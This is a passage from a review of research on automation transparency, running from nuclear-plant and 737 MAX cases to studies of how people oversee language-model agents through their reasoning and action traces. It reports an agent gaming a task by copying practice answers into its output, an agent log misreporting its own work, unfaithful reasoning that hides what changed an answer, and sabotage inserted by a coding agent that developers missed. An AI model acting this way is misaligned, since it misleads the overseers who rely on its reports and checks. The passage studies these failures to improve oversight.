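According to Jamieson's slides, crews also became worse at detecting problems, which the review of 17 experiments linked to the new displays. But the slides compare crews who had the agent with crews who did not. Automating control of the plant can by itself make people less watchful, so the display may not be the cause. The result therefore only weakly supports the claim by Skraaning and colleagues, in their later report for the nuclear industry, that the 2009 experiment showed how transparency can overload operators.

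The agent's crews may also have lost little awareness in the first place. Jamieson and Skraaning used awareness scores, performance, video and interviews to search the 2009 data for moments when operators had lost track of the plant. They identified 17 probable cases and had experts examine each one, but concluded that the decline in awareness they had expected from such extensive automation did not occur.

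The contrast between components and agents is plausible but not yet established. The third experiment differed from the first two in the scale of the automation, the layout of the displays and the crew's role, and it also varied staffing, overview screens and the difficulty of the scenarios. A simpler explanation is that the first two experiments gave operators information they couldn't otherwise have, whereas licensed crews already know the start-up procedure, so a display of its steps adds less.

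The system in the third experiment is nonetheless the closest of the three to those that designers now want people to supervise, which carry out long sequences of actions towards a goal. A display that only lists the steps isn't enough for such a system, because it has to explain why the system has stopped and what the system will do if told to continue.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

No experiment can expose professionals to the consequences of a real failure, so researchers also study accidents. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of automation that its operators could not see. A Lion Air flight crashed 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157 (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*).

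Skraaning and colleagues trace the design behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Boeing wanted larger engines on an old airframe. They didn't fit under the wings in the usual position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This made it easier for a pilot to raise the nose too steeply after take-off and stall. To make the new aircraft handle like its predecessors, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS adjusted the tail to push it down.

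In both accidents a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, which silently pushed the nose towards the ground. Boeing had considered a light to warn pilots if MCAS failed, but later made it part of the warning for another system. Neither the flight crew manual nor the training for pilots moving to the new model mentioned MCAS. Company minutes warned that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification and training, so concealing it also had a commercial advantage.

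Skraaning and colleagues argue that visible automation could have helped the pilots greatly. Their later journal paper, *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, calls the case "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency".

In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues reconstruct the Lion Air flight from the pilots' point of view. The trouble began before MCAS activated. As the aircraft left the runway, the captain's control column started shaking, which warns of an imminent stall. Within seconds, other alerts showed that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about altitude and airspeed. The crew had to work out for themselves which side was right. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer struggled to find it.

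The crew then retracted the wing flaps, a normal step that, unknown to them, allowed MCAS to activate. When MCAS pushed the nose down, pulling back on the column didn't stop it. On this aircraft, pulling back does stop the tail from trimming the nose down if the autopilot is the cause, but Boeing had designed that safeguard to be disabled while MCAS was active. The pilots had no indication of which system was pushing the nose down.

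Even so, the captain kept the aircraft flying by using a thumb switch to undo each of 21 MCAS activations. He then handed over the controls without telling the first officer what he had been doing. The first officer did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

The captain's actions show that a pilot can respond correctly without understanding the cause of the problem. He could have justified each correction by saying that the nose was dropping and the switch brought it up. But he didn't know about MCAS, so he couldn't have told his colleague why the nose would keep dropping. His skill alone didn't give both pilots a shared understanding of the problem, but a message saying that MCAS was moving the tail might have.

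### The limits of an accident as evidence

The accidents show that hiding an automatic function can contribute to disaster even with trained crews, because the pilots could not tell which system was acting or predict whether their response would work. An experiment with students and a simulated robot would probably not reveal the disabled safeguard.

The 737 MAX crashes can't show how much an MCAS display would have helped, because there was no comparable flight with one. The Ethiopian crew provides a partial comparison. According to Barshi and colleagues, those pilots supposedly knew about MCAS and had recently reviewed how to disable it, yet they also crashed. Background knowledge was apparently not enough under that much pressure. A live indication might have been enough, but it would have competed for the pilots' attention with a shaking control column and several other alerts.

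The content of the indication would also matter. MCAS acted because its sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so a display of its reason would have shown the same false information. That would have matched the false stall warning and might have made a frightened pilot more inclined to let the nose drop. To be useful, the display would have had to show that the sensors on the two sides gave different readings, or at least which system was moving the tail and how to stop it.

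The accidents also do not show what the pilots knew, because nobody could pause the flight to ask them. Investigators had the cockpit voice recording and the aircraft's data, so Barshi and colleagues often write that a pilot "might" or "may" have noticed something. They also consider it possible that the captain was not fully conscious of his own corrections.

Other changes might have prevented the crashes without adding a display. Skraaning and colleagues ask whether an invisible MCAS would have been safe if it had compared several sensors, or if airlines had maintained the sensors better. They point out that electronic stability control in cars also works silently and saves thousands of lives a year. Accident investigators don't study invisible functions that work well, so a collection of accidents will make invisibility look more dangerous than it is.

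Researchers could use a flight simulator to test the effect of a display that shows what MCAS is doing and which sensor it is relying on. All crews would take off with one faulty sensor, some with the display and some with an ordinary cockpit. The researchers could compare how soon each crew identified the cause, whether it regained control, and whether the pilot handing over the controls could tell the other what to expect.

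## Whether better information leads to better judgement of advice

The navigators in the ship experiment only had to interpret a plan. In many jobs, a person accepts or rejects a system's recommendation, so a good display should help them tell good advice from bad. The recommendation itself can make this harder. *Automated decision aids* (2023) compared people looking for conflicts between aircraft with and without an aid. With the aid, they were more accurate when it was right but made more errors when it was wrong.

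Some researchers have therefore suggested giving operators the information without the advice, so that they have to think for themselves. Earlier experiments on transparency couldn't test this because they always added information to a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the information from the recommendation in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*.

### One mission on three displays

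Their participants were 142 students at the University of Western Australia. Each completed 120 short missions, 60 with a recommendation and 60 without. In each mission, they chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area, based on travel time, how easily others could discover the vehicle, and fuel use. Lower figures were better, and each mission gave the three measures different weights. Symbols on the map marked conditions such as traffic or a thunderstorm, which changed a vehicle's figures if they lay on its path.

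In the example below, a storm on vehicle 2's path adds 14 minutes to its journey, but the system adds only 10. The weights and the arithmetic error are the researchers' own examples, and the other figures are invented.

| Measure | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2, correct | Vehicle 2, system's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes) | 45% | 32 | 20 + 14 = 34 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 40 | 55 | 55 |
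| Fuel | 10% | 60 | 50 | 50 |

Vehicle 1 is better on time and discoverability, which together carry 90% of the weight. Because of its mistake, the system rates vehicle 2 as faster. It then counts time and fuel (55%) in favor of vehicle 2 and only discoverability (45%) in favor of vehicle 1, so it recommends the wrong vehicle.

Gegoff and colleagues randomly assigned each student to one of three displays. The basic display had only the map and the weights, which were enough to choose correctly, but the student had to add 14 to 20 herself. The medium display added bars with the system's final scores, here 32 against 30. To find the mistake, she had to work out the correct score of 34 and notice that it didn't match the 30 shown. The high display also showed how the system had reached each score, with a storm symbol and "+10" above the bar, so she only had to compare that number with the +14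 on the map. If the system had overlooked the storm altogether, the symbol would have been missing.

The fuller displays therefore added no facts about the mission. They showed the system's working, which is useful mainly for checking it.

Some errors made no difference to the advice. If vehicle 1 needed only 25 minutes, it would be faster than vehicle 2 whether the storm added 10 minutes or 14, so the system would recommend the right vehicle despite the wrong figure. The system recommended the wrong vehicle on 17.5% of missions and gave good advice with faulty information on roughly one mission in six. After each choice, students with the medium or high display had three seconds to say whether the information had been accurate.

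### What the extra information changed

Students chose correctly on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without one. Accepting every recommendation would have given the correct choice on 82.5%, so the students and the system did better together than either did alone.

When students had a recommendation, extra information raised their accuracy to 91%, a gain of about four or five percentage points (p = 0.01). Without a recommendation, their accuracy with the extra information was 86%, not significantly better than with the basic display. Gegoff and colleagues had predicted the reverse, that the information would help people more when they had to decide for themselves.

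This split is less certain than it appears. The direct test of whether information helped more with a recommendation than without one was not significant (p = 0.28), and one result can be significant and another not even when the two are similar. The students with extra information also had to judge its accuracy on every mission and received feedback on those judgements, while the others looked at a blank screen for three seconds. Some of the gain may therefore have come from having to check the information.

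More detail didn't clearly improve choices either. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the medium and high displays, although correct decisions took 15.7 seconds with the high display and 19.9 with the medium. Students also rated their workload lower with the high display, probably because comparing two numbers is easier than redoing a sum.

Recommendations made students slightly worse at judging whether the information was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one (p = 0.04), a difference of less than one mistake in 60 missions. The direction of this effect fits the theory that people look less closely once they have an answer. The workload ratings fit it too, since extra information raised them significantly when students had to choose unaided but not when they had a recommendation.

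The experiment had no SA probes, so its nearest measure of comprehension is the accuracy judgement, which covers only part of what an operator should understand. A student who sees "+10" on one part of the screen and "+14" on another knows that the system has made a mistake, but she may not know whether the mistake changes the answer. Recommendations improved the students' choices but did not improve their performance even on this narrow measure. A researcher who had recorded only the choices could easily have concluded that the students understood the system better.

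### When the advice is often wrong

In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) varied the aid's reliability. They gave 193 people 120 missions, always with a recommendation and with either a medium- or a high-transparency display. The aid was 90% reliable for about half of the participants and 65% reliable for the others. The researchers told participants only roughly how reliable it was.

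A participant who accepted good advice got credit only if she also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. Someone who accepted the right vehicle without noticing a faulty number scored nothing, which is sensible because she had missed a flaw in the system's reasoning.

By this standard, people handled good advice correctly 94% of the time with the high display and 88% with the medium one. Scores were lower for the less reliable aid with the medium display, but did not differ significantly between the two aids with the high display. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency stopped people from rejecting good advice just because the aid was often wrong.

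The strict scoring allows another explanation. The less reliable aid gave faulty information more often, probably including cases where its advice was still right. A participant with the medium display could have accepted that advice but lost the point because she missed the faulty number.

The type of display made no overall difference to how often people rejected wrong advice. With the high display, which showed every step of the aid's arithmetic, people rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the 65% reliable aid, but only 65% of those from the 90% reliable aid. They therefore accepted about a third of the more reliable aid's wrong advice. With the medium display, people rejected 67% of the more reliable aid's wrong recommendations.

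The drop from 76% to 65% is plausible, since checking seems less worthwhile when an aid is nearly always right, but the evidence for it is weak. The published p-value of 0.02 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. The more reliable aid also made at most 12 errors per person, some of which didn't affect its advice, so each person's rate of correct rejection depends on only a few missions. And because the experiment didn't include eye tracking, it can't distinguish people who didn't check from people who checked and misunderstood.

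### Agreeing more and judging better

Overall accuracy does not distinguish an operator who understands advice better from one who only agrees with it more. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The first row of this table shows an operator's decisions with a basic display, and the other rows show three ways a fuller display might change them.

| Change in the operator | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
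|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (basic display) | 70 | 10 | 6 | 14 | 84 |
| Agrees more often | 76 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 87 |
| Recognises good advice better | 76 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 90 |
| Also catches more errors | 76 | 4 | 3 | 17 | 93 |

An operator who merely agrees more often still improves from 84 to 87 correct decisions, although she now catches 11 errors instead of 14.

Researchers use two measures from signal detection theory to separate these changes. H is the proportion of right advice that the operator accepts, and F is the proportion of wrong advice she accepts. The function z converts each proportion into a distance from the mean of a normal curve, in standard deviations.

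Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the operator is better at telling right advice from wrong, and a more negative c means she is more inclined to agree. In the table, agreeing more often hardly changes d′ (from 1.67 to 1.77) but moves c from −0.31 to −0.76. If she instead gets better at recognising good advice, d′ rises to 2.17 and c moves to −0.56. If she also catches more errors, d′ rises to 2.68 and c returns to −0.30.

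The experiments with uncrewed vehicles mostly resemble the third row. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six of their group's experiments and found that fuller displays led people to accept correct advice more often. Both sensitivity and the bias towards agreeing increased, but how often people rejected wrong advice did not change significantly.

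The findings that transparency improves accuracy and that it increases agreement therefore partly reflect the same result. If people accept more right advice and reject wrong advice as often as before, the formulas give both higher sensitivity and a stronger bias towards agreement. This is better than blind agreement, which would have led people to accept more wrong advice too. But the benefit is in recognising good advice, and the displays are usually meant to help operators catch errors as well.

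Evidence from other tasks is similar. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens in which transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation and also made them depend on it more. This is a good trade-off for an operator who loses a little time whenever she wrongly rejects advice. It is less favorable when accepting a single bad recommendation can cause a collision, because the risk of accepting one stays about the same with the display.

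More information can raise or lower the rate at which people correctly reject wrong advice. In one experiment, RoboLeader's short reasons cut acceptances of wrong advice by two thirds. But a 2021 vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues found that more transparency made people reject wrong advice less often and become worse at telling it from right advice.

The design of the displays may be part of the problem. In several of the vehicle experiments, the high display also put a green outline around the bar of whichever vehicle the system rated better on each measure, and a table labelled the vehicles "better" and "poorer". When the system makes a mistake, these cues can favour the wrong vehicle. In the storm example, an operator would see the "+10" that exposes the mistake, but would also see vehicle 2's travel time outlined in green as the better one.

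### Trying to make operators check

Tatasciore and colleagues thought people might study the system's working more carefully if they had asked to see it. They ran two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, in which the aid was right 80% of the time. Each student completed 50 missions with a low display, 50 with a high display, and 50 with a choice of display.

In the first experiment, students looked at each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty, and then picked a display before seeing the recommendation. They chose the high display on 39% of missions. Twelve students never chose it and four always did. Students rated the missions on which they chose it as harder than the others (5.5 against 3.9 on a ten-point scale), but a larger financial penalty for mistakes did not significantly change their choices. In the second experiment, students saw the low display first and could click for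 more information at any time, which they did on 43% of missions.

Letting students choose between the displays did not make them better at judging advice. In the first experiment, they accepted 91% of the correct advice when they could choose, 92% when they always had the high display and 88% when they always had the low one. Neither correct rejections nor sensitivity differed significantly in either experiment. Students also rated their workload higher in the first experiment when they had to choose.

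The result doesn't show that the high display was useless when people asked for it. They asked for it on harder missions, where they would probably have made more mistakes anyway. The high display also didn't significantly raise overall sensitivity in either experiment when students had no choice, so letting people choose it may have added little benefit. In the second experiment, only students who used the display in their final block, after they had practised, showed a benefit.

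Operators who decide for themselves when to look may also miss faulty recommendations, because a mission can look easy even when the recommendation is wrong. If the system has added 10 minutes instead of 14, the low display doesn't show the error, so the operator has little reason to ask for the calculation. Students seem to have asked for help when they doubted themselves, which is different from doubting the system.

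Telling operators when to doubt the system hasn't worked much better. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested 131 students on 200 missions with an aid that was right 75% of the time. For about half of the students, each recommendation was labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which they were told meant 90% and 60% confidence.

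Students used the labels. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice, but also more of its right advice. Across all missions, the labels did not improve accuracy. The labels affected how often students agreed with the aid, but didn't help them identify which of the doubtful recommendations were wrong. The high display didn't help them use the labels better either.

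Pharmer and colleagues also found that showing students an aid's confidence as they steered a ship away from another vessel improved neither their compliance with its advice nor the safety of their manoeuvres. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the vehicle task included prompts to slow down and check the display whenever a participant's trust was inappropriate. The prompts did not improve accuracy.

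### Giving people the context first

With all of these displays, the operator's task is to evaluate the system's answer. Another approach is to help her form her own view of the situation before she sees that answer. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested this in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*. Participants recruited online played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether a probe should attempt a landing.

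Some participants began with three screens of context, showing the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere. Others saw the same screens and had to answer a question about each. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then studied six charts of the proposed landing path, covering things like heating and acceleration, and decided whether to land or abort. They saw the AI's recommendation only after deciding, and could then change their minds.

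Each of the two experiments had 90 participants. In the first, the AI's recommendation was always right. Even before they saw the recommendation, people who had seen the context agreed with it more often, typically on 80% to 95% of missions, compared with 60% to 85% for the control group (p = 0.0001). Because the AI was always right, this means the context improved their first judgements.

The second experiment is the more useful test because the AI was right on only 60% of missions and failed in particular weather conditions. As people received more context, their acceptance of wrong advice fell towards 40% (p = 0.0006). Their acceptance of right advice tended to rise, so they were not becoming more suspicious of everything. By contrast, the RoboLeader participants who saw more information about the roads had rejected more good advice as well as more bad.

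Srivastava and colleagues call agreement between the person and the AI "shared situation awareness". This measure works when the AI is always right but is misleading when the AI is right 60% of the time. They treat 60% agreement as the ideal, yet on ten missions a person could reach it by accepting all four wrong recommendations and only two of the six right ones. The separate figures for right and wrong advice are much better evidence. The researchers acknowledge that they could not directly verify that situation awareness had improved.

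They also conclude from the fall in wrong acceptances that context helped people recognise the AI's "error boundary", the conditions in which it fails. But a participant could reject a recommendation to land because they saw a dust storm near the landing site, without having noticed that the AI generally failed in such weather. The researchers could have tested this by describing a new set of conditions and asking participants whether the AI would get it right.

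The context groups also had the advantage of learning the AI's own assessment of the conditions, which was always correct, after they had judged whether the conditions were safe. The control group never received this assessment. If the AI's assessment confirmed that conditions were risky, the context groups had good reason to question a later recommendation to land.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of order, although Srivastava and colleagues present their technique as a way to order information. The control group never saw the context, and every group made its own decision before seeing the AI's. The results show that relevant facts about the situation helped people judge advice, but not that the same facts would have helped less if given after the recommendation.

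### Context compared with an explanation

A follow-up study, *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024), compared context with a one-sentence explanation of the AI's recommendation. The analysis included 180 participants in four groups, which received context, an explanation, both or neither. The AI was again right on 60% of missions.

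The two papers share participants. Srivastava and Feigh took their data for the context group and the group with neither aid from the earlier experiments, and collected new data only for the two groups with explanations. The 2024 paper's finding that context helps is therefore not a replication. The comparison between context and explanations is also weaker than if they had recruited all four groups together and randomly assigned people to them.

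People given neither context nor an explanation made the right final decision on about 70% of missions, compared with about 80% for people given either or both. The three aided groups did not differ significantly. People given only an explanation changed their decisions to match the AI slightly more often than people who had context. Srivastava and Feigh take this as evidence that context protects better against over-reliance. Their overall test shows that the groups differed, but not which ones. The evidence for a difference is also weaker than they report, because the published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, not the stated p < 0.0001.

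The explanations were unusually easy to check. They named two or three of the six charts on the screen, and when the AI was wrong, the researchers had the explanations cite charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the recommendation. A participant who read the explanation and looked at those charts could see that the reason was poor. This would have been harder if the AI had cited only two charts that happened to support its mistake.

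## Reading the reasoning and action traces of language-model agents

Most of the displays described so far gave brief reasons in a fixed format, such as a symbol, a number or a line of text. People increasingly supervise language-model agents, which produce much longer explanations. A language model is a program that generates text, and an agent uses one to choose actions such as opening web pages, running programs and editing files. The agent also writes out what it is doing and why as it works. The record of these steps and stated reasons is its action trace.

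Operators can rarely read an agent's entire trace. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about five. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, 67% of survey respondents said they check an agent's reasoning, logs or steps. Users of the trace display in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) typically started from an overview and opened the part relevant to a question they already had. Operators who read this way will tend to miss errors they have no reason to suspect.

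The trace may also misstate why the agent acted. The display for choosing uncrewed vehicles showed the figures behind its recommendation, even when those figures were wrong. A language model generates its stated reasons as more text, and it can give a sensible reason for an action that had a different cause.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. One common test plants a cue in the question, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. If the cue changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, researchers count the reasoning as unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reviews these tests and reports the objection that the model's account may be incomplete because space was limited, rather than false. The distinction matters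 for research on models, but in both cases an operator who has to account for the answer is not shown the cue that changed it.

Readers can also misjudge how a model uses its own text. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, studied the reasoning that two models wrote while solving 15 simple maths problems. To find out which earlier sentences a given sentence depended on, they deleted the earlier ones one at a time and had the model write the sentence again. If its meaning changed, they concluded that it had depended on the deleted sentence. Then 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions, each time choosing which of four earlier sentences the later one depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that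 choice was right only about 40% of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question was which earlier sentence led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that gave the distance.

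This example also shows a limit of the test. The model needed the distance to solve the problem and could still have stated it a sentence later. A reader could therefore get the question wrong and still know why the model answered 540 metres. The experiment is good evidence against treating a trace as a diagram of causes, but weaker evidence that readers misunderstand the main reason for an answer.

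Users of the leading commercial models often don't see the original reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries of it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that even a faithful trace can make errors hard to find. Whether people catch an agent's errors is therefore a separate question from whether the trace gives its real reasons.

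### Small errors in a long trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents. Magentic-UI's standard trace consists of a plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

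In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The table shows how often the person and the agent together ended up with a wrong result.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what annual aquarium passes would save a family over four visits | 10 of 12 |

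The aquarium errors were small but changed the answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

In the pizza task's one failure, the log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant read the log and believed it. If asked to justify the order, the participant could have honestly cited the log, even though it was wrong.

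For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, to judge finished tasks. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to evidence. The third, a specification, listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

People recognised 39% of the wrong results with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. These figures don't establish which summary is best, because each summary was tested on its own tasks, only two of which had wrong results. The specification also took the longest, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others.

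In their written explanations, participants who accepted a wrong result most often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. This justification is true and relevant but far too weak, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

### Faster and surer, but no better at catching errors

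The third study tested a display built around the specification. The display linked every requirement and assumption to its source passages and screenshots, so that a person could jump to the evidence. Twelve new participants each checked four results with this display and four with the standard trace. Half of the results were wrong.

Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the standard trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rightly describe this as no meaningful improvement. The counts in the next table, derived from their published averages, make the result look worse.

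| Outcome | Standard trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right result (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new display did not help people catch more errors. Their accuracy rose only because they accepted two correct results that had been rejected with the standard trace.

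The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a right one. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases, so feeling unsure would no longer help an operator decide which results to double-check. However, there were only 11 wrong acceptances with each display. The range of plausible effects on confidence barely excludes zero, and the range for time saved includes zero.

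The green ticks may have contributed to this problem, because the researchers filled in the specification from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display showed a tick beside it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have made their accuracy with the two displays more similar.

Other studies of language models differ on whether people's confidence exceeds their accuracy. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites work by Fernandes and colleagues in which long reasoning traces could lower people's performance and leave them poor at judging it. But in *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations, and the explanations raised accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%.

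### Finding facts in a finished run

People may understand an agent better if they can at least find out what it did. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had eight participants each study two finished runs. In one, an agent had trained an image classifier, and in the other, it had tried to improve the instructions for a language model that answers medical questions. Participants saw one run in AgentGUI, which has separate views for the agent's activity, use of time, files and commands. They saw the other in an existing dashboard that organises the same kinds of information differently. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as where the time went and what files the agent produced.

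With AgentGUI, people took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 (p = 0.023) and got 93% right instead of 80% (p = 0.031). The p-values come from a test that swaps the labels of the two displays within each person. With eight people, there are 256 combinations of swaps, and eight of them gave an accuracy difference at least as large as the observed one.

With only eight participants, the study shows little more than that this tool probably helps people look things up faster. The accuracy result depends heavily on one participant who scored 50% with the dashboard. Without that person, the dashboard's average would have been about 84%. Each run had only two readers per display. Zhao and colleagues also removed one question afterwards because it had no correct answer, and accepted additional answers to two others. Such changes could affect the results of a study this small, though they would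 hardly matter in a large one.

The questions also told participants where to find the information, so they did not have to work out what was worth knowing. In one of the medical runs, the agent copied the answers to its practice questions into the final instructions, which the task did not allow. The result scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. A supervisor of that run most needs to understand that the perfect score was worthless, but she could correctly name every file the agent had saved and still miss this.

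### Defects that pass the checks

A coding agent's work often comes with evidence of success, such as a passed test. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when that evidence is incomplete in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks and an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, so it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

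Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The visible defects aren't a fair comparison, because participants couldn't move on to the next task until the checks passed.

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose this error, and neither would the sensible step of testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues went through the logs to see how far people got in each of the 71 cases.

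| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect by other routes. The largest drop-off came early, when people reran the example or asked the agent to "check" its code without considering what might be wrong with it. In another five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the person did not grasp what it meant, which roughly matches the distinction between perceiving something and comprehending it.

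The researchers also tracked participants' eye movements with smart glasses and their heartbeat and breathing with a watch. None of these measures was a reliable sign of good oversight. Across all participants, eyes came to rest less often per minute when people fixed a silent defect than when they missed one, but among the 16 people who fixed one and missed the other, the difference was reversed. Heartbeat and breathing did not distinguish successes from failures.

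Behaviour was more revealing. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught it. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect, so not all of it reflects more careful checking.

Self-reported confidence was nearly useless for distinguishing defects people fixed from those they missed, averaging 4.30 and 4.12 respectively in the first round. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more, at 4.14 and 3.49. Asking operators what they checked may therefore be more useful than asking how sure they are, although people who have just found a defect will naturally feel they were thorough.

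After three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, though not more frequent. Practice may explain some of the rise.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence, because the second group had only six people and some defects were much harder than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

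Warnings don't always work either. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings from a monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### Agreeing with flawed reasoning

A programmer can test code by running it, but many judgements can't be tested this way. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people one moral case each, with a picture, a short scenario, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and edited the rest to remove a necessary step or add a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

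| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 16% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Agreement was correlated with trust in the system (0.82). People were less likely to report an error if they agreed more (−0.29) or trusted the system more (−0.45).

The correlations could arise because people stop looking for errors once they like the verdict, or because people who find an error trust the system less. Everyone answered the question about errors first, which could also have influenced the ratings that followed. Park and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that agreement reduces attention.

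The effect of tone is clearer, because the researchers varied it at random. When the reasoning used phrases like "without doubt", 41% of people reported an error, compared with 47% for neutral wording and 50% for hedged wording. Agreement and trust did not change significantly, so the researchers would not have found the effect with a questionnaire about trust.

Missing steps are the most serious problem. People found them the hardest errors to notice, and they were also the most common kind when Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six models, accounting for roughly 56% to 68% of cases. Unfaithful traces often have the same flaw, because the model leaves out the cue that changed its answer. Readers are therefore probably worst at noticing the flaw that matters most for understanding why a model acted.

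Palod and colleagues tested real reasoning text on exam problems too hard for their participants to solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The researchers conclude that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not the answers are right, but their results support a weaker claim.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
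|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
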